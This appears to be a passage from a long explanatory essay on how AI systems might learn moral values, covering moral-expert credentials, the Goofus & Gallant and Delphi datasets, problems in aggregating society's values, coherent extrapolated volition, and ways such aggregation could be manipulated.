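A scale with only two directions may also fail to represent the people the prejudice harms. X keeps its scale to one dimension "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), and expects to add more as its data grow. More dimensions might help a third group show up as a camp, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the formula might then start bridging differences in tone or humour, which matter much less. Adding dimensions also would not help a group too small to affect the fit. If 95 of 100 raters,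 drawn equally from the two main camps, approve of a note that insults a small religious minority, and the five members of that minority object, the note's intercept is 0.65. The note passes easily, and under the 66 per cent rule the five objections count as errors on the objectors' records.

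## How a learner could recognise a morally sound source

The 95 raters who approved of the insulting note were wrong and the five who objected were right, but nothing in the ratings shows this. To side with the five, a learner would need some other way of recognising good moral judgement. People looking for moral advice have the same difficulty, and philosophers disagree about how far they can overcome it.

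### The credentials problem

In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked the Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath how anyone could identify a moral expert. McGrath compared the task with choosing a weather app. If an app predicts rain within half an hour, its user can go outside and check without knowing any meteorology. Cobblers may have different theories of shoemaking, but a customer can tell whose shoes are comfortable and last. The moral philosophers Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, will sometimes give opposite advice. But to decide which of them is more reliable, a listener has to use their own moral judgement, which is what they wanted help with.

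Philosophers call this the credentials problem. Someone with sound moral views can pick a good adviser but hardly needs one, and anyone who needs one because their views are bad will probably pick a person who shares them. Pierson pointed out that a sense of direction is different, because a man who always gets lost can still discover that his wife doesn't by noticing that they reach their destination when she navigates.

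A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose that moral questions have correct answers, and that a learner rates advisers by how often they agree with its own opinions on yes-or-no questions. If the learner is right with probability q, the adviser is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose a learner trusts whichever adviser it agrees with more often. If the learner is right 90 per cent of the time, it will agree with an excellent adviser (right 95 per cent of the time) on 86 per cent of questions and with a terrible one (right 30 per cent of the time) on 34 per cent, so it will choose well. A learner that is right only 30 per cent of the time will agree with the excellent adviser on 32 per cent and the terrible one on 58 per cent. It will choose the terrible one, and more questions will make it more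 confident in that choice. A learner that guesses will agree with every adviser half the time, so it can't tell them apart.

McGrath (2023), in a summary of her book *Moral Knowledge*, says that we credit people with unusual moral insight mainly when they agree with us on particular issues, and seldom when their judgements often conflict with ours.

The problem doesn't affect all moral advice. A student may believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows more about what each of them did. Someone in a quarrel may ask a stranger who is in the right, because the stranger has no stake in it. McGrath calls this impure moral deference, and a learner can check such an adviser's knowledge or impartiality in ordinary ways. Advisers are harder to check in cases of pure moral deference. McGrath's example is a man who knows all the facts about factory farming.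 Eating meat still seems fine to him, but he believes it is wrong because his wife says so.

Most people find this man odd, although they wouldn't if he took her word about a left turn. McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents the oddity as a problem for moral realists, who think that moral questions have answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such answers exist, some people should be better than others at finding them, and the rest of us should be able to rely on those people as we rely on geographers. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that the man looks odd because his wife is his peer, someone no better placed to judge than he is. It would be just as odd for him to ask someone standing at the same window whether it was raining.

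If this reply is right, it applies less to machines. A machine that starts without moral views isn't anybody's peer, so it isn't strange for it to take somebody's word. But like the learner who guesses, it can't use its own opinions to work out whose word to take.

### How novices choose between experts

People who know nothing about a subject sometimes choose sensibly between experts who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examines how they could be justified in doing so. His novice either has no opinions about the subject or doesn't trust them enough to use them. A juror is in a similar position when two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see it, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is.

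Experts usually give arguments, but a novice can seldom tell whether the technical premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. The novice can still notice who answers objections. If one expert always does and the other never does, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first knows more. He is more doubtful about quick, fluent replies, since a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much.

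A novice can also ask what other experts think, directly or by looking at credentials, which show that earlier experts approved of someone's training. Numbers alone can mislead here. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If Yusuf has asserted a claim and Xenia then agrees with him, her agreement should change the odds that the claim is true by a factor of

P(Xenia agrees | claim true, Yusuf asserts it) / P(Xenia agrees | claim false, Yusuf asserts it)

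If Xenia always follows Yusuf, she is certain to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so her agreement adds nothing. If she judges independently and is right 80 per cent of the time, her agreement multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Three people like that would multiply the odds by 64, while a thousand who always follow him would not change them. Goldman therefore denies that a novice should believe creationists if they outnumber evolutionary scientists. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle Goldman relies on, about opinions that aren't independent, is not true in general. For instance, a follower who accepts every true claim but would reject one false claim in five multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

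Evidence about an expert's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites research showing that 38 per cent of published studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when non-profit organisations sponsored them, compared with 5 per cent when drug companies did. A reader who knows no oncology can use that fact. Such evidence helps less when everyone in a field has the same bias, because any expert a novice consults for a second opinion will share it.

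Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers without expert knowledge, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy later. In 2001, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Likewise, most people can't say what is wrong with a car, but they can see whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Once novices have identified a few experts in this way, they can reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend.

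Even small children may be able to start like this. Goldman tentatively suggests that a child who hears an adult mention the cat can usually see the cat and see that the adult is looking at it. The child could learn from many such cases that people mostly talk about things they are in a position to know.

When an adult tells a child that it is wrong to hit her sister, the child can't see the wrongness as she can see her sister. McGrath thinks children absorb most of their early moral knowledge from the people around them, and that this can be real knowledge even if they can't give reasons for it. That seems right for a child whose family and neighbours have sound views. But a child who grows up among slave-owners will absorb their views by the same process, and may not notice any difference.

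### Possible checks on a moral adviser

Goldman's methods need a fixed point that novices can see for themselves. In ethics, the obvious candidate is the many cases on which nearly everyone agrees. A learner could test its sources on these cases, then trust the ones that pass when it faces harder cases. Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* lists some points on which ethicists who advise hospitals agree. For example, a patient capable of making decisions may refuse all treatment, and a relative who decides for a patient should say what the patient would have wanted.

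Such a test would catch people whose moral judgement is generally poor, and anyone who reverses every answer. But most people would pass it, including those with one serious prejudice. A man who despises one religious group might agree with his neighbours about murder, theft, promises and the care of the sick. He could answer 99 questions out of 100 correctly and still be a very bad guide on the one about that group. A hostile source could also pass by answering the easy questions honestly.

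A learner could judge a source better by its answers to contested questions, if there were some way to check those answers. McGrath suggests using changes of mind. If you and a friend have often disagreed, and after more thought and experience you have usually come round to her view, you have some reason to think she is right about what you disagree on now. This is better than counting agreements because it allows for cases where she was right and you were wrong. But people also come round to a friend's views because she is charming or persistent, so the evidence is better if something other than the friend changed your mind.

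Pierson and Gibert asked whether one could do the same with history. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath accepted that this counts in favour of utilitarians, although one would have to compare their record with that of Kantians and others. The comparison would be hard to make fairly, because people remember the reformers whose causes won and forget the rest. It would also mean judging the past by today's opinions. A learner in Bentham's time that judged him by the opinions of the day would have counted his views on animals as a mistake.

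According to McGrath, reformers face a further obstacle. When a wrong practice is common, many otherwise decent people take part in it, and their decency is evidence that the practice is acceptable. This evidence is misleading, but following it isn't unreasonable. A machine that learned to trust people with good records on uncontested cases could make the same error, because those people would be vouching for the practice.

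A learner could also look at what happens after people take a source's advice. McGrath thinks we get some feedback of this kind, and gives the example that unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice. This is the closest thing in ethics to checking a mechanic's work by seeing whether the car starts. If somebody follows an adviser for years and their friendships and family life improve, the adviser probably understands something about how to treat people. However, doing the right thing can leave a person worse off, as when someone reports a crime by their employer, and a society may be quiet because the people it mistreats are afraid. Deciding which consequences count as good also takes some moral judgement, though often only a little.

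A learner might instead look at the quality of an adviser's reasons. Singer's criteria for a moral expert mostly concern reasoning: the ability to avoid fallacies, some understanding of moral concepts, acquaintance with the main theories, knowledge of the relevant facts, and time to think. McGrath replies that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify. Philosophy professors easily meet the criteria and still contradict each other, so some of them must be wrong. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that nobody could be a moral expert, or advise others as one, without knowing moral theory. Even if he is right, knowing theory wouldn't guarantee expertise. The Harvard ethicists don't think their competence depends on settling which theory is correct.

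Goldman allows a weak sense of "expert" that covers someone who knows all the evidence and arguments in a field but has reached the wrong conclusions. In ethics, good reasoning may often show only that a source is an expert in this sense. Asking for reasons is still useful, because a learner can check some of the facts and logic in them. The learner may also find that the disagreement is about a fact, which the Harvard ethicists say is true of many of their hard cases. A learner that only copies verdicts can't do either of these things. McGrath points out that someone who accepts a moral view on another person's word usually doesn't understand why it is true, and can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

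Consistency is easier to test than the quality of reasons, and a machine could test it on a large scale. An adviser who condemns an act on Monday and approves of the same act on Tuesday must be wrong once, unless something relevant has changed. But an adviser may be consistent and still be wrong. McGrath makes this objection to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgements of particular cases until they fit together. Somebody who starts from vicious judgements can follow the method perfectly and end up with a consistent but vicious system. The method can lead to knowledge only if some of the starting judgements are already sound.

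Consistency between words and conduct is weak evidence too. In research that Pierson and Gibert mention, ethicists were more likely than other people to believe people should give to charity, but they didn't give more. McGrath compares them with doctors who smoke outside the hospital, since nobody doubts the doctors' medical knowledge because they smoke.

A morally sound source also needs goodwill, which is separate from factual accuracy. A kind uncle may know nothing about pensions, while a financial adviser who understands them well may recommend whichever pays the highest commission. A learner needs some evidence of both. In ethics the two are harder to separate, because a person who doesn't care what happens to other people is unlikely to judge well how to treat them.

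Goodwill also gives the learner a check that doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. A learner with no opinion about slavery could still see that slave-owners profited from it, and give less weight to their defence of it. This works for the same reason as Goldman's example of drug companies, and it has the same limit, since everyone in a society may profit from a practice without noticing. Kindness also doesn't always extend to everybody, and the 95 raters in the example may be generous only to their friends and to strangers who resemble them. How they treat the people the note insults would be a more informative test, but a learner that uses it has already decided that those people deserve decent treatment.

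This would require deciding only a little in advance, and McGrath describes the difference between moral and other expertise here as one of degree. A learner with a few sound moral beliefs can use these checks to find advisers who know more than it does. A learner with no moral beliefs, or bad ones, can't start, so every practical system for learning ethics has to take its first judgements from somebody.

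### Goofus and Gallant

Allen, Smit and Wallach, the advocates of bottom-up ethics whom Baum quotes, want machines to emulate praiseworthy behaviour, but someone must first identify which behaviour is praiseworthy. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip whose writers had already identified it. The strip has run in the American children's magazine *Highlights* since the 1940s and shows two boys in everyday situations, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does.

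The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips from 1995 to 2017. They replaced the boys' names with pronouns, then labelled everything Gallant did as normative, meaning in line with what society expects, and everything Goofus did as non-normative. They trained several models on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best model was BERT, which is small by today's standards. It labelled 90.8 per cent of the test sentences correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent without this training. Twenty people who did the same task matched these labels 81.8 per cent of the time.

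The correct answer was whatever the cartoonists had decided, and BERT had seen nearly 700 of their decisions, so this result doesn't show that it had better moral judgement than the people. The people may also have been answering a different question. Frazier and colleagues used the same procedure as for their other labelling tasks, in which they told participants to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising. It isn't surprising when a small boy takes the biggest slice of cake, for example, even though Gallant wouldn't do it.

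To see whether what the models had learned applied to other stories, the team tested them on two more kinds. One set came from *Plotto*, a book of stock plots from the 1920s, and the other from fans' summaries of science-fiction series and films. Paid workers supplied the labels.

| Test | Commonest label (approximate share) | BERT, comic strip only | XLNet, comic strip only | Best model after further training |
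|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

XLNet is another language model of about the same age as BERT. The share of the most common label follows from the accuracy, precision and recall that Frazier and colleagues report. On *Plotto*, a program that always gave the most common label would have done as well as BERT. BERT did learn something from the strip, because it was right about half the time when it chose the rarer label, compared with a quarter for random guessing. But much of the final accuracy came from further training on labelled sentences from the new stories, and so from new human judgements.

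The test also used only sentences on which people largely agreed. Five workers judged each one, and the team discarded a *Plotto* event if more than one worker dissented and a science-fiction event if any did. This removed 345 of 900 *Plotto* events and 355 of 800 science-fiction events. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the models would do on contested cases.

The researchers had to use their own judgement several times about what was praiseworthy. They left out strips from before 1995 because social conventions had changed so much since the 1940s, and they removed *Plotto* events that were overtly racist or misogynistic. Both decisions were sensible, but a learner that trusted Gallant in every decade would have had no reason to leave out the older strips. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their models reflect American values and ignore context outside the sentence.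 They also warn that somebody could swap the labels and train a model to prefer Goofus. That model would learn the opposite lesson from the same sentences, just as the votes in Dawid and Skene's method fit two opposite accounts of who is reliable.

About five years later, in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tried to add the reasons behind the labels. They started from a published list of 54 human values and kept the 27 that a model found in the strips. For 400 examples, they asked three paid workers each to name the values that the action upheld or violated. Agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The workers would probably all have preferred Gallant, but they disagreed about what made him better, partly because one action can reflect several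 values.

The team then asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about each example five times, kept the most frequent answers, and had human reviewers check them. Asking one model five times will usually give more consistent labels than asking three people, but any bias in the model will affect all five answers. The team also stated in the prompt whether the action followed or violated social norms, based on which boy had done it, so GPT-4o was explaining a verdict that the cartoonists had already given. This is a reasonable way to build a dataset, but it doesn't test whether a current model can tell a sound moral source from a bad one. The six 2026 models that Robinson and colleagues tested did judge their advisers, but on downloads, purchases and code, where the researchers knew the right answer.

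### Delphi

A comic strip about manners covers few of the moral questions that adults face. Delphi, a 2021 system that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations, learned from a much larger and more varied collection. According to Al Nahian and colleagues, its developers built this collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, by combining four existing datasets. These include Social Chemistry, which has 292,000 annotated situations, and Moral Stories, which has 12,000 short stories by paid writers.

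Al Nahian and colleagues object that much of this material came from online forums such as Reddit, so it may include inappropriate and biased examples that lead to biased verdicts. But the forums mainly supplied the situations, while paid workers supplied the judgements. A forum where people describe their quarrels will contain too many quarrels and too few acts of kindness, which affects which situations a model learns about. The quality of its judgements depends more on the workers. If they share a prejudice, replacing Reddit with a better source of situations won't remove it.

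Using the comic strip instead of the forum doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that their material is better because it was written to teach children how to behave. That purpose is evidence of goodwill and care, and it probably makes the labels cleaner. But it doesn't show that the writers were right, since writers in a society with worse values could have created their own Gallant with just as much care.

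Al Nahian and colleagues also complain that Delphi gives a verdict without the principle behind it. A user who thinks the verdict is wrong has no stated reason to examine and can only compare the verdict with their own opinion. Naming a principle would help the user see where they disagree. But a model can learn to attach plausible principles to bad verdicts as well as good ones, and GPT-4o attached principles to verdicts it had received from somebody else.

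## Whose values an AI should learn from

An AI that has to learn its first moral judgements from people could learn them from the whole public. Baum identifies three reasons for building an AI that follows the combined views of society. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, so it seems unfair for a few programmers to build in their own ethics. Many programmers would also rather not think about ethics and hope to leave it to the public. Finally, a large crowd may judge better than one person.

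The third reason conflicts with the first. The claim that the crowd's values lead to better results needs a standard of "better" that comes from outside the crowd. Otherwise, it only means that the crowd approves of its own views. Somebody has to choose that standard, which is what the first reason tells programmers not to do. Baum therefore concentrates on the first two reasons, and argues that both are weak because society has no single combined view for a machine to find.

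### Three decisions before the first vote

The designers must decide who has standing, how to measure each person's views, and how to combine those views into one that the machine can act on.

Most countries deny children the vote, but about a quarter of humanity is under 15, and young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay people. Parents often look after their children's interests, but people living a thousand years from now have nobody so close to speak for them, though they and their descendants could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Baum also considers robots that manage livestock. A robot that learned how to treat cattle only from farm managers might be harsher than the farmhands it replaced. If it somehow also learned from the cattle, it might treat them better, or even conclude that they should go free.

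Measuring values is difficult because people don't hold one consistent set of views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that copied her driving would go fast, but one that followed her views on how people ought to drive would go slowly and save fuel. Either car could be said to follow her real values. The choice matters, since in one study he cites, a self-driving car's energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming.

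The method of measurement can also change the answer greatly. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value future gains and losses compared with present ones, in which yearly discount rates ranged from minus 6 per cent to infinity. At minus 6 per cent, a harm ten years away counts for 1.86 times as much as the same harm today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the studies covered money and others health, but Baum thinks much of the range comes from differences in method.

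Aggregation can fail even when everyone's views are clear. Suppose three people rank three policies:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier | A | B | C |
| Yasmin | B | C | A |
| Zoltan | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the machine picks, a majority would rather have another one. Counting how strongly each person feels might settle the matter, but the machine would then have to compare the strength of different people's feelings. Some people also refuse to trade certain values against anything. One person may hold that nobody should ever pollute heavily and another that nobody should ever restrict driving. If the machine takes both at their word, it has to reconcile two opposing views that are both infinitely strong.

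The designers can't leave these decisions to the public, because a public vote already needs a rule about who votes and how to count. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. The designers also can't tell the AI to work out who should have standing by consulting society, since they would first have to tell it whom to consult.

### How far the argument reaches

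Baum concludes that designers can't avoid thinking about ethics by adopting society's values, and that the fairness argument for adopting them holds only in a weakened form. The first conclusion seems right. The second depends on how much one expected from fairness. A designer who gives every adult an equal vote has made a moral decision, but she may not know how they will vote on euthanasia, and they may overrule her. Baum accepts that following society reduces how far designers impose their own views. If nobody can avoid imposing some views, fairness could only have required designers to impose theirs less.

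The history of women's suffrage also shows that an unjust electorate can correct itself. But the correction took a long time, and women could march, write and argue with the men who had the vote. Cattle and people who aren't born yet can't do any of this, so an electorate is much less likely to correct a mistake about their standing.

Choosing the machine's values directly, instead of having it follow society, has similar problems. A programmer who builds in utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much welfare as possible, still has to decide whether the welfare of animals, future people and AI systems counts. Baum makes this point himself, and thinks these decisions can matter more than whether the machine follows society at all. They matter least where every reasonable rule gives the same answer. Almost any electorate, however a designer surveyed it and counted its opinions,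 would say that a car shouldn't run over a pedestrian to save its passenger a minute. A cautious designer could try several rules and let the machine act with confidence only where they agree. Somebody would still have to choose a rule for the remaining questions.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) distinguish combining people's opinions from combining the moral considerations in a single case. Their example is a system that must decide whether a social media post may show "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph. They list three relevant facts about the photograph: it shows a naked child, it is in the public domain, and it is historically important. Removing it is good on the first count, neutral on the second and bad on the third. Keeping it is bad on the first and good on the other two.

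If the system counts only the good marks, keeping the photograph wins two to one. If an option needs at least two good marks to be permissible, the system must keep the photograph. But if a single bad mark rules an option out, the system may neither keep it nor remove it. All three rules use the same facts and marks.

A company could avoid choosing one of these rules by asking the public whether to keep the photograph. But each person who answers must still weigh the child's dignity against the historical record, and the company sees only their verdict. Baum and Slavkovik say that social aggregation moves the moral weighing elsewhere, often to where nobody can inspect it. They count RLHF as social aggregation because it combines people's preferences according to a rule, though developers seldom call it a rule. A reward model trained on thousands of such verdicts contains no explicit statement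 of how it weighs dignity against the historical record.

The argument shows that a developer who reports only that "the public decided" has left out part of the explanation. It is conceptual, though, and doesn't show that the hidden weighing gives worse decisions than an explicit formula would. People often judge a particular photograph more sensibly than they could write a rule for all photographs.

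### What people would want on reflection

People's present opinions may rest on mistakes, and some designers would prefer a machine to follow the opinions people would have if those mistakes were corrected. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and "had grown up farther together".

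Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is to get the diamond. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could examine Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred and that he made up the excuse. It would also find that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that the plan would horrify him if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

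The AI would work out such a volition for everyone, then act where the volitions cohere, meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. A clear, strong wish of 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. Objections would count for more than proposals, so it would be easier to stop the AI from doing something than to make it act. If people's volitions were too unpredictable, the AI would shut down or ask its programmers.

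Yudkowsky gives several reasons for including everyone. He writes that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". They may also be wrong without knowing it, like people who thought slavery was normal, and building their principles into a machine would preserve the mistake. If the AI served only some people, the rest would have a reason to fight over who builds it.

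He tests this by supposing that programmers from al-Qaeda were writing a superintelligence and were honestly afraid of getting it wrong. Neither he nor they would ever accept advice to adopt the other's values. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, imagine what it would think if it knew more, and include the whole world. Both could agree to this because each expects clearer thinking to prove it right. At least one side must be wrong about that, but they can agree on the method without first settling which.

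This doesn't escape the circularity in Baum's argument, and Yudkowsky says so: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He would start with the billions of people now alive and let them decide later whether to include, say, chimpanzees. He hopes the starting rules need only be good enough, since people's volitions could then rewrite them. But those volitions would belong to the people who had standing at the start.

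Yudkowsky warned in the paper that it was already out of date and that he might drop the idea within a year. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on a reference site, keeps the main idea, which is that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew everything it knew and could consider all the arguments, then act on the answer to the extent that most of them would want the same thing. Nobody has yet built such a system, and the article recommends it only to developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI a complicated goal.

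### Would reflection remove cruelty?

If Bostrom's worry about "base or evil preferences" is justified, a machine that learns from everyone might do terrible things on their behalf. Excluding the wicked is also risky because, as Bostrom points out, the people most eager to exclude others may be worse than those they exclude.

Yudkowsky replies that anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something better, and that the idea of something better came from a human mind. A person who recoils from an imagined dreadful future has the ability the AI needs, and the AI would build on that reaction. He thinks extrapolation would bring out what is good in people, but says he isn't sure.

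Reflection would probably remove some cruelty. A man who wants to drive out his neighbours because he thinks they poison wells would lose that reason once he learned that they don't. Someone like Fred, who is ashamed of his hatred, would give it up if he became the person he wants to be. It's harder to see what would change a man who knows the facts, is proud of hating his neighbours and wants to get better at it. Yudkowsky's AI would ask him which of his desires he wants it to count, and he would include the hatred. McGrath's objection to reflective equilibrium applies here too, because a person can make vicious judgements consistent without giving them up. Growing up longer with other people might soften him, but he might also win some of them over to his hatred.

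The requirement of coherence would help, because someone proud of their hatred would not get their way if most people strongly objected. But it protects only those whose own objections count or who have allies among the voters. Bostrom mentions the danger that people would block protections for animals or digital minds. Under a rule that favours objections, a fairly small group with a strong interest in cheap meat might be able to block protections for animals.

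Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that it is wrong to have children, because bringing people into existence can harm them but can't benefit them. His argument implies that humanity should die out. Baum supposes that Benatar didn't want this before he took up philosophy, and thinks Benatar's earlier view was better.

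One philosopher's view is little evidence of what billions of people would conclude, and Baum says nobody yet knows whether such cases are typical. Benatar's view would also have to win wide agreement before Yudkowsky's AI acted on it. When Baum calls it a worse view, he relies on the common-sense opinions that reflection was meant to test. The example is still useful because it raises the question of what supporters of extrapolation would do if most people agreed with Benatar after reflection. Supporters who would refuse to go along rank a moral standard of their own above everyone's extrapolated wishes.

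How people reflect could also change the result. Yudkowsky expects that growing up together would make people nicer. Baum points out that groups suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that people working largely alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. The designers would therefore have to decide whether people in the imagined reflection think alone or together, and for how long.

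### Counting cruel people without serving their cruelty

Another approach uses people's present wishes but gives some more influence than others. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. He argues that such a machine wouldn't become cruel by learning from cruel people, because it can learn what people want without adopting their wants, just as criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. In his example, an official takes bribes to pay for his children's education. The machine would learn that he wants his children to do well, not that it should take bribes, and would look for a way to help them that doesn't hurt anybody.

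This is a good answer for a machine that keeps its knowledge of people separate from its own aims. It is less reassuring for a language model, which learns to reproduce the official's demand for money as readily as his hopes for his children. The answer also works best when the harm is only a means to something else. A sadist wants the suffering itself, so no harmless substitute would satisfy him. Russell accepts that machines may need to treat such people's wishes differently.

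Suppose forty people enjoy watching someone being tormented. The victim loses 3 units of satisfaction and each onlooker gains 0.1. The total change is

40 × 0.1 − 3 = +1

A machine that maximised total satisfaction would let the torment continue, even without any cruel aim. With 400 onlookers, it would accept almost any loss below 40. If it excluded the pleasure people take in the cruelty, the total would be −3 and the machine would stop the torment.

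Counting votes would be worse than adding up satisfaction. With 25 onlookers, total satisfaction is negative, at −0.5, but a majority vote would still allow the torment by 25 to one.

The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted to count people's preferences but exclude antisocial ones such as sadism, envy and malice. He argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that our duty to help people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this kind of exclusion "laundering" in his 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences*, and compares it with filtering outcomes. A constitution that forbids torture filters outcomes, because it rejects torture however many people want it and whatever their reasons. A right of this kind would protect the victim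 without anyone having to examine the onlookers' motives, but only against harms that somebody thought to list.

Laundering excludes certain preferences, not the people who hold them. Each onlooker still has a full say about wages, bus routes and his own safety, and if the crowd turned on him tomorrow, his loss of 3 would count like anyone else's. In Harsanyi's view, a person with hostile feelings remains a member of the moral community, but those feelings have no claim to be counted. This avoids much of the risk of excluding people as mad or unfit, since anyone the designers misjudged would lose his say on only one matter.

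### Who decides what counts as malice?

The onlookers may say that they are watching a sport, keeping up a tradition or seeing justice done. Some of their pleasure may be innocent, such as enjoyment of the music and the company. Their gains add up to 4 and the victim's loss is 3, so the total turns negative once more than a quarter of the gains count as malicious. A rough judgement would be enough here. If each onlooker gained 0.3 instead of 0.1, more than three-quarters of the gains would have to count as malicious, and the result would depend much more on who made the judgement.

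The onlookers would win a vote on the question by forty to one. If the designers decide, they impose a moral view of their own, though a modest one that most people would accept in other settings. They could go by what each onlooker would decide if wiser, but that would raise the doubts about reflection again.

A machine would also struggle to identify malice from what people do. Two people may vote for the same tax on the rich, one out of envy and the other because she wants a hospital. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a complete record of someone's behaviour fits several accounts of what they want. The machine could test whether the person would still want the outcome if it hurt nobody. The woman who wants a hospital would be just as happy if an oil well paid for it. But someone who watches another person suffer, and would walk away on learning that the victim was an actor, wants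 the suffering.

This test might catch the sadist, but it would miss much of the harm that sincere people do. Many people in 1950s Britain who thought homosexual acts should remain a crime took no pleasure in anyone's punishment. They believed they were protecting families or obeying God. Their preference would survive the laundering, and so would that of a man who has a low opinion of some ethnic group and honestly believes that segregation is good for everybody. Harsanyi's exclusion removes ill will, but bad values don't always involve any. A designer who wants to exclude these views as well has to argue that they are wrong, whatever the motive.

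### Changing who counts

The decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation also create opportunities for manipulation. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) uses "manipulation" for anything people do to shift society's combined values towards the result they prefer. This includes teaching ethics, which Baum considers a good thing, as well as rigging a survey. He distinguishes manipulation of a system's design from manipulation after the designers have fixed the rules.

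| Decision | During design | After design |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only one's allies | Kill one's rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Draw voting districts to favour one side | None, because Baum treats any change to the counting as design |

A designer could manipulate the outcome in ways that are hard to notice. She could list the rules that a reasonable person might defend, work out which would give the result she wants, and choose that one. This weakens the defence that a designer who picks a procedure doesn't pick the outcome, because she may be picking both if she can simulate the vote beforehand. A public explanation of the rule wouldn't expose the manipulation, since her stated reasons could be good ones.

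Someone could influence a machine that follows the values of living people by killing some of them. In Baum's scenario, one country builds a superintelligence and, to be fair, has it follow the values of every living human. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons, kills everyone in the first, and the machine then follows the values of the second. Baum thinks states would seldom kill to influence an ordinary system, but they might to influence one that could run the world.

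Past killing affects whom an AI can consult. Without genocide, Indigenous peoples would be a much larger share of the population of the Americas. Baum says they tend to give more moral weight to future generations and the non-human world, so a system that counts only the living gives these values less influence than they might have had. Nobody can say how much less, because imported diseases also killed many people and might have done so even if the Europeans had meant no harm.

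If AI systems ever gain standing, creating voters could change a result as effectively as killing them. Suppose 900 people oppose a policy and 100 support it. Somebody who runs 801 copies of an AI that supports it wins by 901 to 900. This resembles a Sybil attack, but a perfect identity check wouldn't stop it, because every copy would be a separate moral agent with a real claim to be heard. AI systems could be denied the vote merely because they would outnumber everyone else, but Baum's earlier paper compares this to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. If AI systems do get the vote, though, whoever can afford the most hardware might control the result. Giving each family of copies one vote would remove the incentive to make more, but it would seem unfair once the copies had run separately for years and come to disagree. If the copies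 remained alike, an attacker who found a way to change one copy's values could change them all.

This is still mostly hypothetical, since Baum notes that few AI systems follow society's combined values and that researchers built those mainly for experiments. More immediately, he argues that a system designed only to follow society has no basis of its own for objecting to some of the worst manipulations. If standing belongs to everyone alive, the victims of a massacre lose theirs, and a count that leaves them out is correct by its own rules. The law may forbid murder, but in a dictatorship, society didn't choose the law. To object, the system then needs some other moral principle, which its designers have to supply.

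Baum suggests, as one possibility, a mixed design in which the AI would mainly maximize well-being but follow society's values wherever doing so reduced well-being only slightly. The massacre would then count as a terrible loss whatever the survivors thought of it. But the onlookers' enjoyment also counts as well-being. If the figures of 3 and 0.1 measure how people feel, the total is still +1, and the AI would let the torment continue unless its designers had also excluded pleasure in cruelty or given the victim a right against it.

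## Public consultations as a source of training data

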